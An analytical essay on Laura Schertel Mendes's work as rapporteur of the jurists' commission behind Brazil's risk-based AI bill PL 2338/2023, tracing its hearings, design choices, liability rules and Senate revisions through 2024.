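# Laura Schertel Mendes on Brazil's risk-based AI bill, PL 2338/2023

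## Mendes and the Senate's commission of jurists, 2022

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) would regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. It would prohibit some uses of AI, attach extra duties to others according to the harm they might do, and give people affected by AI systems enforceable rights. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it in 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and in October 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies. Pacheco took the text from a commission of jurists that had worked through most of 2022. Laura Schertel Mendes was the commission's rapporteur, the member who drafts and presents the report.

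Mendes is a data protection scholar who teaches law at the University of Brasília and at the Brazilian Institute for Development, Education and Research (IDP), where she directs a centre on the internet, law and society. *Laura Schertel Mendes*, a short profile from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also lists a doctorate from the Humboldt University of Berlin and a seat on Brazil's National Data Protection and Privacy Council. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission.

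### Three bills and a replacement

A bill that passes one chamber of Brazil's Congress goes to the other for review. If the second chamber amends it, the bill returns to the first, which decides on the changes before the president signs or vetoes the result. The Senate's AI bill therefore went to the Chamber of Deputies, which was preparing a special committee to examine it when Congresso em Foco published *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025). Either chamber can also replace a bill's whole text with a new one, called a *substitutivo*.

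In 2022 the commission's task was to draft one substitute for three AI bills: PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had passed in September 2021, and the Senate's PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* attributes PL 21/2020 to Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, PL 5.051/2019 to Senator Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 to Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo.

Much of the argument over that substitute was about how to regulate AI. If a company uses AI to screen job applicants, a principles-based law states general aims, such as fairness and transparency, and leaves companies, regulators and courts to work out what those aims require. Rights-based regulation gives a rejected applicant a claim to enforce, perhaps to an explanation or to review by a person. Under risk-based regulation, the company's duties grow with the likely harm, so it would have more duties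 when screening applicants than when filtering spam. Rules can also apply *ex ante*, before a product is in use (a bias test, a licence, an outright ban), or *ex post*, chiefly through compensation for harm.

The usual point of comparison was the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022 and became law in 2024. It bans a few practices, sets testing, documentation and other duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI alone.

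PL 21/2020 was deliberately principles-based. Bismarck defended this approach at the commission's opening meeting, and his defence is in the minutes and transcript, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He said that he and his colleagues had not tried to foresee everything AI might involve, and that they wanted patents, university research and wealth for Brazil.

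Cueva described the bill in more detail in a speech at a June seminar, printed in the Senado Federal's stenographic record, *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). He said the bill gave priority to innovation and industry self-regulation, alongside respect for fundamental rights. Its drafters had taken the idea of weighing risk in context from the European proposal, but left out the bans and any advance definition of high risk because they expected sector rules and self-regulation to keep up better with the technology. They had taken decentralised supervision from the United States. Compensation would depend on proving fault.

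PL 21/2020 already included a risk-based approach. An article quoted in *Brazil's Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a written analysis that the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), a Washington group, sent to the commission, told the state to intervene in proportion to each system's specific risks and their probability, compared with its potential benefits and with the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. ICNL argued that the bill lacked factors for telling a high risk from a low one, and expected arbitrary enforcement without them. It suggested considering how many people a system affects, how severe the harm could be, how much control humans keep, and how easily anyone could detect and repair the damage.

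Tainá Aguiar Junquilho, who teaches at the University of Brasília and IDP, pointed to the same gap at the first public hearing, on 28 April, when she asked who was supposed to do the classifying, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that day. José Renato Laranjeira, speaking for the research group Lapin and a coalition of more than 50 digital-rights organisations, said PL 21/2020 would cut back protections Brazilians already had under the general data protection law, the LGPD, for example by requiring transparency only where a system affected fundamental rights. His criticism was more serious, because later rules could clarify a vague law more easily than they could restore a right that a statute had narrowed.

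### How the commission worked

Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022. Cueva's speech for the delivery of the finished draft, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (Senado Federal, 2022), lists its 18 members. Several, like Mendes, came from data protection: Danilo Doneda, Bruno Bioni, and Miriam Wimmer of the ANPD, the national data protection authority. The commission began work on 30 March with a 120-day deadline, which Pacheco later extended by another 120 days.

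Under Mendes's plan, the commission consulted others before drafting. Over four days in April and May it held 12 panels and heard about 60 guests from universities, companies, industry associations, government and civil society. It also received 102 written submissions. On 9 and 10 June it held an international seminar whose speakers included officials from the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court. Five subgroups covered concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk categories and impact assessment, incentives for innovation, and supervision. The members approved a final text on 1 December. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had opened the commission's first meeting, later became rapporteur of the committee of senators that rewrote the text.

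The timetable had critics from the start. Laranjeira thought 120 days was too short for such a complex subject. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, agreed that rules were needed but worried about Brazil's speed, since Europe, China and the United States were still debating theirs. Doneda, a member of the commission, had warned on opening day that AI lacked the settled concepts that internet and data protection law already had when Brazil legislated on them. Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at the São Paulo business school Insper, thought instead that the law was late, because researchers had already documented AI systems restricting Brazilians' fundamental rights.

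### What the hearings left in dispute

Mendes co-chaired the April panel on regulatory models and asked it whether Brazil should regulate AI by risk or by rights. Laranjeira wanted both. The LGPD covers all processing of personal data and adds precautions for the riskier kinds, and he thought an AI law should likewise cover every system without imposing the same obligations on each. Hartmann called the choice a false one. He said Brazilians have constitutional rights that no AI statute can discard, and risk is inherent in the technology, so lawmakers only have to decide how much weight to give each.

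The lawyer Ana Paula Bialer disagreed with most of this. She pointed out that a single statute would cover very different settings, including the design of antibiotics and foods, where bias is a remote concern. She argued that detailed rights and duties would become rigid and get in the way. She preferred principles, certification, technical standards and codes of conduct, with command-and-control regulation in reserve if self-regulation failed. She also objected to declaring whole sectors, activities or technologies high-risk in advance, because that ignores the safeguards a particular company has put in place.

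Industry testimony answers part of her objection. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers, told the hearing of 29 April that risk should be judged by purpose. His example, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), was a driverless vehicle, which poses different risks when sowing seed on a farm than when driving on a city street. Classifying by purpose avoids condemning an entire technology, but it does not address Bialer's point about safeguards, since a careful company and a careless one with the same purpose would still be placed in the same category.

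Fabro Steibel, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, liked the European scale of risk but said Brazil would have to decide for itself what belongs at each level. He noted that facial recognition in policing raises a different question in a country with Brazil's history of racism, and that farming might deserve encouragement that a European list would not include.

The sharpest attack on PL 21/2020 was over liability. The bill's main rule was fault-based liability, which requires a victim to show that someone acted carelessly or worse, whereas strict liability requires proof only of the harm and its cause. Anderson Schreiber, of the State University of Rio de Janeiro, told the hearing of 13 May that Brazil's civil code already applies strict liability to activities of more than ordinary risk, so if the legal system leaned either way, it was towards strict liability.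 He also thought that a single regime for all AI, like one for all of medicine, made little sense. In the same session, Caitlin Mulholland, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, argued for strict liability as the general rule, partly because systems built on mass data tend to harm groups of people (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

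Camargo wanted liability to depend on the level of risk, and cited a 2020 European Parliament resolution that kept fault as the test for low-risk systems. Hartmann was wary of relying on strict liability alone. He argued that developers build AI to reach decisions nobody can fully predict, so the law should require proper methods in advance rather than guaranteed results.

Bialer favoured having the existing sector agencies enforce the law because they know their fields, and doubted that Brazil could fund and staff a new agency. Hartmann also cited expertise, but as a reason for a specialised independent agency. Laranjeira proposed a central body to coordinate the sector regulators, possibly a restructured ANPD. Camargo's proposal was similar in outline but did not name the ANPD. This agreement between a digital-rights coalition and a manufacturers' association, which are not obvious allies,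 suggests that companies were also worried about many agencies each issuing their own rules.

### Which of Mendes's positions were already formed

Her speech on 30 March was about constitutional rights and legal certainty. She listed uses of AI in medicine, policing, courts, credit and hiring, and gave examples of failures, such as a mistaken diagnosis, a hiring tool trained on biased records, and a person jailed because a face-recognition system misidentified them. She said regulation could reduce those risks and would give investors the certainty they need. Citing the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she added that suitable rules could lead to systems designed to detect discrimination. She said any law should, among other things, be faithful to the constitution, fit with existing statutes, leave room for innovation and be compatible with rules abroad.

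Mendes presented risks, rights and oversight as themes for debate and, according to Senado Federal, stressed that no draft existed. She was not yet arguing for grading AI by risk. Cueva, not Mendes, described the European risk-based model that morning.

By 28 April her questions had become more pointed. After the panel on regulatory models had spoken, she asked what concrete measures the pending bills contained to mitigate risk, and said the legitimacy of a future law depended on a clear answer. The question was implicitly critical of PL 21/2020.

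The fullest statement of her thinking that spring is her stocktaking of 18 May, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She was summarising other people, partly from fellow members' notes, so not every sentence is her own view, but her conclusions were firm. She said the law should treat applications differently according to risk and context. She considered compensation after the event necessary but insufficient, and said the system also needed ex ante instruments graded by risk. She also said the commission should discuss banning some uses; panellists had mentioned facial recognition for public security and machines that decide on life and death.

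Mendes gave two reasons for going beyond principles. The first was that principles guide judges well but do not always guide developers and companies, who need specific duties and procedures. Bialer had offered some evidence against this a few weeks earlier, saying that companies were already demanding LGPD compliance from one another before the ANPD had enforced the law. But the LGPD contains defined duties and penalties as well as principles, so the example shows companies responding to a fairly concrete statute and does little to support a bill like PL 21/2020.

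Her other reason was discrimination. Machine learning is very good at extracting patterns from past examples, and where the past is racist, a system can repeat and entrench those patterns. In some areas, Mendes said, learning from the past "means precisely not repeating it" (translated from Portuguese). She therefore called for standards, audits and obligations along the whole chain from developer to user. At the June seminar, she returned to the point, saying that Brazil's inequality and structural racism could worsen many of AI's risks and that the commission would have to take this into account.

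Mendes's stocktaking is less reliable as a measure of agreement. She reported "a great consensus" (again in translation) on the need for regulation and its timing, and a certain consensus, across all 12 panels, that principles required concrete rules to give them effect. Almeida's unease about Brazil's pace does not fit the claim about timing. Bialer had asked for a law of principles and advised against spelling out rights in detail, although she too wanted more concrete principles and regulation with some enforcement power. Most speakers in the debate on regulatory models leaned toward Mendes's view, but the dissent came from the side that would go on resisting detailed obligations.

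By May she had not taken a position on some other matters. She recorded the experts' criticism of fault-based liability but left open whether AI needed its own liability regime or existing law was enough. She noted that even decentralised enforcement would need some means of coordination, which the pending bills did not provide, but she did not say which body should provide it. She also had not said which uses of AI she would prohibit.

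## The draft law she presented in December 2022

On 1 December 2022 Mendes took the commission through the draft it was about to approve, hurrying through the last parts (Senado Federal, *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). By then she had answers to questions she had left open in May, including which uses to prohibit and who should pay for harm. Pacheco presented the bill as the commission's text (*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, 2023), so her summary can be checked against its articles. Her account was mostly accurate, but some articles are broader than she made them sound and others are weaker.

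She said the draft had three pillars: rights for people affected by AI, risk classification, and governance duties for those who supply or use AI. The commission thus combined the two approaches that witnesses had debated in April, regulation based on risk and regulation based on rights. The Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), delivered on 6 December, states that the draft aims to reconcile the two.

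### Rights at every level of risk

Mendes said the rights would apply at every risk level, as long as the system affected the person claiming them. People could demand to know in advance that they were dealing with AI, ask for an explanation of its output, contest that output, and ask for a human to take part in the decision. They would also have rights to privacy and to non-discrimination, including the correction of bias. They could enforce all these rights before agencies or courts, individually or collectively.

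The articles grade these rights by the effect on the person, not by the system's category. Anyone affected may ask for an explanation, which the company must give free of charge within 15 days, extendable once by another 15. The rights to contest a decision and to ask for human review apply only if the decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects the person's interests. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the operator must find another effective way to reconsider the case. If the consequences may be irreversible or endanger life, a human must make the final decision.

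This gives some protection against harms that the risk categories miss. It also creates uncertainty for the lowest-risk systems, because the bill does not define "affected" or set a minimum threshold for the right to an explanation.

One article in the rights chapter forbids anyone to use an AI system that may cause unlawful or abusive discrimination, even through criteria that look neutral. It allows differences in treatment that have a reasonable and legitimate justification. Mendes did not count this article among the banned uses, but it might matter more in practice than any of them, since it covers every AI system in the country and reflects her argument from May about machines that learn from a racist past.

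### How the draft sorts systems

In the draft, a "provider" develops an AI system and an "operator" uses one professionally. Mendes explained that the commission had avoided the word "user" because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer.

Before a system goes on the market or into service, its provider classifies it in a preliminary assessment. Mendes called this simple, because the provider only has to check whether the system is on the high-risk list. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk must keep a record of the assessment. The authority can overrule the assessment, and can penalise one that is fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. Providers of general-purpose systems must assess the uses they indicate for them, which is the draft's only rule specifically for such systems. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before Mendes spoke.

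At the top of the scale is excessive risk, which means prohibition. Mendes named three uses:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful or dangerous to their health or safety;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a particular group, such as children or disabled people, to similar effect;
- social scoring, in which the state ranks people by their behaviour or personality with a single universal score.

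She added that the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups was perhaps not much of an innovation, because the consumer code already forbids comparable practices.

The wording of the bill differs from her summary in two ways. The bans on subliminal techniques and on exploiting vulnerability also cover behaviour "against the foundations" of the law (quotations translated from Portuguese), which range from human rights to free competition. A company could not easily predict what that phrase forbids. The social scoring ban applies only where the state uses scores "illegitimately or disproportionately" to control access to goods, services and public policies, so a government could defend a scoring scheme as proportionate.

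Mendes treated real-time biometric identification in public security, such as live facial recognition, separately. Police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed it and met certain requirements. The article also sets stricter conditions that she did not have time to explain. It requires a judge's authorisation connected to an individual criminal case, and it limits use to crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. An official must review each match before acting on it. Until Congress passed the specific law, police could not legally scan faces continuously in public places.

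The tier below these is high risk, for which the bill lists 14 purposes, including critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and the management of workers, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency response, the courts, autonomous vehicles that could injure people, health, biometric identification, several kinds of policing, and border control. Uses on neither list are legal and subject to lighter duties.

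### What companies and governments would have to do

Mendes said that a few governance measures, mostly about transparency, would apply to all systems. That understates the relevant article of the bill, which sets six minimum requirements for every provider and operator. They include information security, lawful use of personal data, proper separation of training and test data, and data management to prevent discriminatory bias. She mentioned bias-related data management only as a duty for high-risk systems, but the bill requires it for all systems and sets more detailed rules for high-risk ones.

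For high-risk systems, the bill also requires documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, an inclusive development team, and technical measures to make results explainable. Human supervisors must be able to override the system or stop it.

In her speech, she mentioned the largest extra duty, an algorithmic impact assessment, only briefly. A qualified team with functional independence has to identify the system's foreseeable risks, estimate how likely and serious the harm would be, test for discrimination, and justify any remaining risk. The company sends the result to the authority and keeps it up to date. The conclusions become public, except for trade secrets. This partly answers Bialer's objection to fixed categories, since the assessment takes a company's own safeguards into account, although they do not move a system out of the high-risk category.

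Mendes said the commission debated at length whether to give government its own chapter, and settled on a single article of additional duties. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must hold a consultation and a hearing. It must log who uses the system and why, and make explanation and human review easy to obtain. It must also publish its preliminary assessments whatever the risk level, and stop using a system if it cannot substantially reduce the risks.

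The same article forbids government biometric systems from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. The rule is clearly meant to protect people, but an agency that cannot record race will struggle to check whether its face-recognition software makes more mistakes with black people, even though the article also requires it to use data tested for discriminatory bias.

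### Liability, the authority and sandboxes

Liability depends on the system's risk category. Providers and operators of high-risk or prohibited systems are strictly liable, each to the extent of its part in the harm. For other systems the law presumes fault, so the company has to show it was not careless. Harm to consumers stays under the consumer code, which already imposes strict liability, and Mendes noted that PL 21/2020 had kept this rule too. A company escapes liability if it proves it did not supply, use or profit from the system, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control.

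Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) made the main early criticism of this compromise in a technical note by Lapin for the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede. They accepted that it improved on PL 21/2020 but repeated Schreiber's point about the civil code, since fault, even presumed fault, would remain the general rule for AI. They also thought that limiting each company's liability to its part in the harm could keep victims from getting justice, because it is very hard to work out what each company in an AI supply chain contributed. I think the second objection is stronger, because a victim with an undisputed injury could still be caught between a developer and an employer blaming each other.

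Even under strict liability, victims must prove causation. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, treats this as the hardest part of such cases because victims often cannot show how a system reached its decision. She still defends the jurists' two-track rule and calls its later removal a setback for victims. The original text, however, reverses the burden of proof only in the paragraph on systems that are not high-risk. People harmed by the most dangerous systems would not have to prove fault, but they would get no express help with proving causation.

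Mendes argued that a central authority was needed to receive and examine the impact assessments, keep the high-risk list up to date, and check that companies were meeting their duties. The bill leaves sector regulators in place and requires the authority to coordinate with them. The authority could fine a company up to 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, or suspend a system altogether.

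Her reasons support having one body for these tasks, but don't settle what kind. The draft left that choice to the executive, which could have picked a department of a ministry. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the statute to guarantee the authority's independence and budget, because it would also have to supervise the government's own use of AI. They did not object to an expanded ANPD.

The draft's main measure to support innovation was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new system. Applicants would have to show what was new about their project, what it would improve, and how they would wind it down. They would remain liable for any harm to others. The articles do not specify which legal duties the authority could relax during a trial, so a start-up could not tell from the bill what it would gain by applying.

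### A CV-screening tool and a spam filter

Under the draft, a tool sold to employers for ranking job applicants and an email company's filter that learns to recognise spam both count as AI and need a preliminary assessment.

| | CV-screening tool | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | High risk, because recruitment is on the list | Not high-risk; the provider keeps a record of its assessment |
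| Duties | General duties, plus documentation, logs, tests, stronger bias controls, human oversight and an impact assessment | General duties only |
| Information and explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Contesting and human review | Yes, since losing a job opportunity is a significant effect | Only if a blocked message has significant consequences |
| Liability | Strict | Presumed fault, or strict under consumer law |

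A hiring tool might score women lower because the employer mostly hired men in the past. The impact assessment should reveal this before launch. If it does not, a rejected applicant can ask which factors counted against her and have a person review her application. She can sue without proving that anyone was careless, but she has to show that the ranking harmed her, which is difficult if 200 other people applied. The software firm and the employer are each responsible for their own part. If the employer is a government agency, it should also have held a public hearing before using the tool.

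The email company does not have to produce an impact assessment. It still has to tell people about the filter's purpose, accuracy and use of personal data, and to explain on request why a message went to the junk folder. If the filter deletes a contract offer and a small firm loses the deal, the company can defend itself by showing that it took proper care, but that defence would generally fail against a consumer.

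The two systems differ most in the work required before launch, and much less in the obligations to the people they affect. An ordinary spam filter that silently deletes job applications from an employer's inbox is a harder case. Applicants lose as much as they would from a bad ranking, but the filter probably isn't on the high-risk list because its purpose is not recruitment. Under the rights chapter, an applicant can still contest a decision with significant effects if she finds out about it.

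### A closed list that an authority can extend

Mendes told the commission that the high-risk list "is not illustrative" (in translation), so that everyone could be certain which uses were high-risk. She also said that one reason to have an authority was to update the list. The bill lets the authority add new high-risk and prohibited uses after consulting the sector regulator, holding a public consultation and hearing, and analysing the regulatory impact.

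A list has advantages over a general test of harm. A company can check whether its product is on the list without first judging how dangerous the product is, which it has an incentive to underestimate. A regulator can then verify the answer quickly. Because the authority could extend the list, Brazil would not need a new statute each time a harmful use appeared, and the consultation would give companies some warning.

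The list provides less certainty than Mendes suggested, though. Its 14 headings are fixed, but several are worded broadly. The health entry covers "applications in the area of health, including" diagnostic aids (translated), which, read literally, includes appointment software. Another entry covers services "considered essential" without specifying who decides which services qualify.

The power to add uses is also wide. The bill gives nine criteria, such as the number of people affected, the vulnerability of a group, and whether the harm can be undone. These offer more guidance than PL 21/2020 did and include factors that ICNL had asked for. But a use has to meet only one of them. One criterion is that the system could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service, which is probably true of almost any widely used system.

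An addition would move a product from presumed fault to strict liability and require an impact assessment, or even make the product illegal. The bill gave everyone a year to prepare for the law itself but set no transition period for later additions. It also mentioned only "identifying new" cases (translated), so removing an entry that proved too broad would presumably require an act of Congress. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) likewise reads the list of prohibited uses in the later text as allowing additions but not removals.

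I would keep the updatable high-risk list, with narrower criteria and a transition period. The power to ban is harder to defend because a ban is the law's most severe measure, and the draft let an executive-appointed body impose one using the same loose criteria it would use to require more paperwork.

### Unanimity and early criticism

After the vote Mendes said the members had agreed on the text unanimously and that "there was no dissent" (translated). She repeated the point when the commission delivered its report on 6 December, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Nothing in either transcript contradicts her, but the members argued mostly in private. Claudia Lima Marques, one of the jurists, said they had spoken little in the public meetings and done a great deal in the others. Another member, Thiago Sombra, called the text a starting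 point that would need further debate and changes in Congress.

The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of broad agreement because the commission's membership was narrow. Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, note that it had no black or Indigenous members, although the hearings were more diverse. They direct their criticism of the legislation at PL 21/2020, and cite the jurists' final report with approval for recognising Brazil's structural inequalities. No one in the final vote defended Bialer's preference for a law of principles, either.

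Juliano Maranhão, also a member, told the 1 December meeting that the commission had concentrated on providers, operators, users and the people affected by their systems. It had not dealt with AI's effects on jobs and the environment, or with how to direct investment and public-private partnerships towards developing AI. He expected later policies, and possibly later laws, to cover these. The bill does name environmental protection and labour rights among its foundations, but it does not require reporting of energy or water use, a duty Azevedo and colleagues proposed adding. Leaving out investment mattered politically because it made the draft much more about controlling AI than about building it in Brazil.

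Some of the academic response was favourable. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Oliveira Neto compared five instruments for governing AI against a model of responsive regulation, in which the state starts with cooperation and escalates to penalties. Oliveira Neto concluded that only PL 2338/2023 fully met the model and that PL 21/2020 relied too heavily on self-regulation. The comparison covers the design of the bill and cannot show whether a Brazilian regulator would have the staff to implement it.

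The sharpest objections were about policing. Azevedo and colleagues called the bill an undeniable advance but wanted it to ban facial recognition in public security, predictive policing, emotion recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. They argued that the bill endorsed crime prediction by listing it as high-risk. They also cited a police trial in Wales in which more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts pointed to innocent people. More accurate software would weaken their objection about errors, but not their other objection, that people who expect cameras to identify them may stay away from protests.

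Figueira and colleagues cite a survey of five Brazilian states that counted 151 arrests made with facial recognition between March and October 2019. Of those arrested whose race was recorded, 90.5 per cent were black. The survey does not show how many of the arrests were mistaken, and police already arrest and kill black Brazilians out of proportion to their numbers. Still, it shows that black Brazilians would suffer most of the harm if the safeguards failed.

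Azevedo and colleagues also found a contradiction in the biometrics article, which allows live identification for crimes in progress but only with a judge's authorisation. They concluded that the provision would be unconstitutional because Brazil's constitution lets police arrest someone caught in the act without a warrant. This conclusion seems to go too far, since a law can require a warrant for a surveillance tool without requiring one for an arrest. But they are right that police can hardly obtain a judge's permission while the crime is still happening.

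## Her defence of the bill in the Senate, 2023 and 2024

After Pacheco filed the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023, the Senate set up a temporary committee (CTIA) in August 2023 to examine it together with the rival AI bills. Senator Carlos Viana chaired the committee, and Eduardo Gomes became its rapporteur. On 17 October 2023, the committee heard five of the jurists. Mendes spoke first, by video link, and had about ten minutes to explain the bill's purpose.

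### Systems that fail as people do

In the transcript that Senado Federal published, she argued that AI systems learn from records that people produce, and that those records are often wrong, out of date or biased. She cited Amazon's hiring tool, which discriminated against women because it was trained on the choices of employers who were used to hiring men for certain jobs. People design and operate AI at every stage, she said, and "like us, these systems fail" (translated from Portuguese). She therefore argued that the law must provide ways to correct failures that can deprive people of opportunities or their liberty. People must also be able to understand the criteria by which a system judged them, she argued, and a person or company, not the machine, must answer for the result.

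This argument would hold even if AI were no worse than human judgement. A biased manager also turns women away, but a rejected applicant can hardly challenge a decision if nobody can tell her what it was based on. The argument therefore directly supports rights to explanation and review. It gives less support to outright bans, which Mendes did not mention that afternoon.

Her gravest example was facial recognition. She said that 90 per cent of people arrested in Brazil through facial monitoring were black, and credited the figure to Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a network of public-security observatories. She gave no date or sample. Mendes and Beatriz Kira date the figure to 2019 in their December 2023 essay, *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*. It almost certainly comes from the survey of 151 arrests in five states that Figueira and colleagues cite, so Mendes was using a four-year-old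 partial count as a national figure.

She also named opaque decisions as a risk, along with disinformation and voter manipulation from generative AI before the 2024 municipal elections. She did not mention job losses, energy use, autonomous weapons or people losing control of more capable systems. She based her case on harm already being done to identifiable people, which suits a law built on individual rights. Disinformation fits that law poorly, because a voter misled by a fake video gains little from a right to have an algorithm explained.

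### Rights, risk and a coordinator

Mendes again presented the bill as combining risk-based and rights-based regulation. To show how much risks differ, she compared a spam filter with facial recognition that can put someone in jail, and credit scoring with software that sorts pictures of animals. Bioni added that the same technology, sometimes trained in the same way, might screen CVs or run a website chatbot, so the law has to be based on how the technology is used.

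Mendes defended the draft's enforcement model, which combined a coordinating authority with sector regulators. Without a central authority, she said, nobody would apply the law's principles and rights consistently. Bioni argued that an authority with a view of the whole field could set minimum standards, and each sector regulator could add to them. For instance, a bank and a hospital might buy the same hiring tool, but neither the central bank nor the health regulator specialises in hiring. He conceded that the bill should explain more clearly how the authority would account for its conduct.

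### Maranhão's objection

Maranhão had told the jurists in 2022 that their draft neglected investment. He now linked that concern to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He said these models had turned AI from a trade in separate specialised products into a chain in which some companies supply computing power, data and expertise, others build or adapt the models, and the rest apply them. Building a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. He asked whether Brazil wanted only to apply others' models or also to build its own, and thought it could lead in Portuguese-language AI.

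He said that neither PL 21/2020 nor PL 2338/2023 had specific rules to remove the institutional obstacles to investment. He suggested making public procurement more flexible, because overly rigid purchasing rules were leading government bodies to develop AI in-house. He also wanted easier cooperation between universities and industry, and public research funds spent on computing capacity. He recalled that the commission had discussed such rules and left them out.

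A biased hiring tool harms applicants wherever its underlying model was built, so this does not refute Mendes, but it does show how little her speech said about AI as an industry. Maranhão thought the effect of foundation models on the draft's division between providers and operators was less crucial, but it may matter more for Mendes's purposes, because a Brazilian firm that adapts a foreign model may lack the information about training data it needs to test for bias or explain a result.

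### The charge that the bill was too detailed

Maranhão also relayed a complaint from supporters of PL 21/2020 that the newer bill's detailed governance rules could hold up investment. The lawyers' institute IAB similarly called Gomes's July 2024 version extremely complex and preferred general principles. Brazil's federal audit court had warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation, according to Gomes's report, printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024).

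Mota Alves replied that the bill already contained principles, and that vague laws leave dangerous room for interpretation. In Brazil, he said, even a clearly worded statute often ends up meaning something other than what it says. But if interpreters depart from clear text, more detail provides less certainty than he hoped. Bioni argued more convincingly that a principle of non-discrimination achieves nothing unless people also have rights to explanation and transparency, and companies have to assess the impact of their systems.

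Neither reply shows that each duty in the bill was worth its cost to a small company. Sombra admitted at the same hearing that start-ups did not yet deeply understand how the bill would affect them. But Gomes complained that objections to the jurists' text had been very general, and that one person who had spent five minutes criticising it to him could not say what the solution was.

### Denying that Brazil was copying Europe

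Kira, who teaches at the University of Sussex, and Mendes published their essay two weeks after EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. They reject the idea that the Brazilian bill was a legal transplant or a product of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become the model elsewhere. They acknowledge that both texts regulate by risk, with similar lists of high-risk uses and bans on practices such as social scoring. In their view, Brazil's bill differed because it gave individuals rights they could enforce before courts and agencies, and included rules on civil liability.

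Those differences are real, and they make the denial reasonable for the bill as filed. The Senate cut back both over the following year.

In the essay, Mendes and Kira also criticised a rival text that Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-president, had presented that month. Pontes's text removed the chapters on rights and governance and, to their surprise, impact assessments, which they called the foundation of any risk-based approach. They wanted Gomes to add rules for generative AI, a more detailed risk classification and clearer procedures for exercising rights. On social media, they noted that the EU had left platforms' recommendation systems off its high-risk list because another European law covered them, but Brazil had no such law and its own platform bill had stalled.

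### The bill's passage through the committee

Gomes presented a first substitute on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio, Steibel's institute, said in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) that it had little time to comment. Further versions followed in June and July. Pacheco writes in the preface to *Inteligência Artificial Desafios Regulatórios* (2026), edited by Bioni, Alves, Mendes and others, that the negotiations forced Gomes to produce four substitutes.

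Mendes was less visible in the Senate's public debates in 2024. The programme for the debate of 11 June, in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), does not list her among the 14 invited speakers, although one of them mentioned that she was in the room. Gomes's report counts 16 speakers, some of them former jurists, so it is unclear from the programme whether she spoke. She was also not among the eight guests listed for the 1 July hearing on risk classification, who included Bialer and several business associations. When Gomes presented his final report in December, he thanked Mendes by name along with his advisers. She had evidently stayed involved, but it is unclear from his thanks what she advised.

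The bill stalled for several months. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting it. Gomes published a new version on 28 November, and the committee approved a further revision on 5 December.

### What the senators changed

*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes the committee's text. The plenary passed the bill five days later, after senators filed another 45 amendments and withdrew 14, so the final wording may differ in places.

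| | Bill as filed in 2023 | Committee text, 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Good practice |
| Right to explanation | Anyone affected by an AI system | People affected by high-risk systems |
| Contesting and human review | Decisions with significant effects, at any risk level | High-risk systems only |
| Prohibited uses | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, abusive state scoring | The same three areas, plus crime prediction from personal traits, child sexual abuse material and autonomous weapons |
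| Live biometric identification | Only under a specific federal law, with a judge's authorisation | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Liability | Strict for high-risk and prohibited systems, presumed fault for the rest | No such two-track rule |
| General-purpose models | Provider assesses the uses it indicates | Extra duties for models posing systemic risk |
| Copyright | No payment for training | Disclosure, a right to object, and payment |

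The bill kept the main structure of Mendes's design. Duties still grow with risk, and developers or users of high-risk systems must still assess how those systems affect fundamental rights. The enforcement system (SIA) is close to the hybrid she had described, with the data protection authority (ANPD) coordinating the sector regulators. The ANPD directly supervises only businesses that have no sector regulator, a smaller role than the original draft allowed. But the bill now names the ANPD as the authority instead of leaving the choice to the executive.

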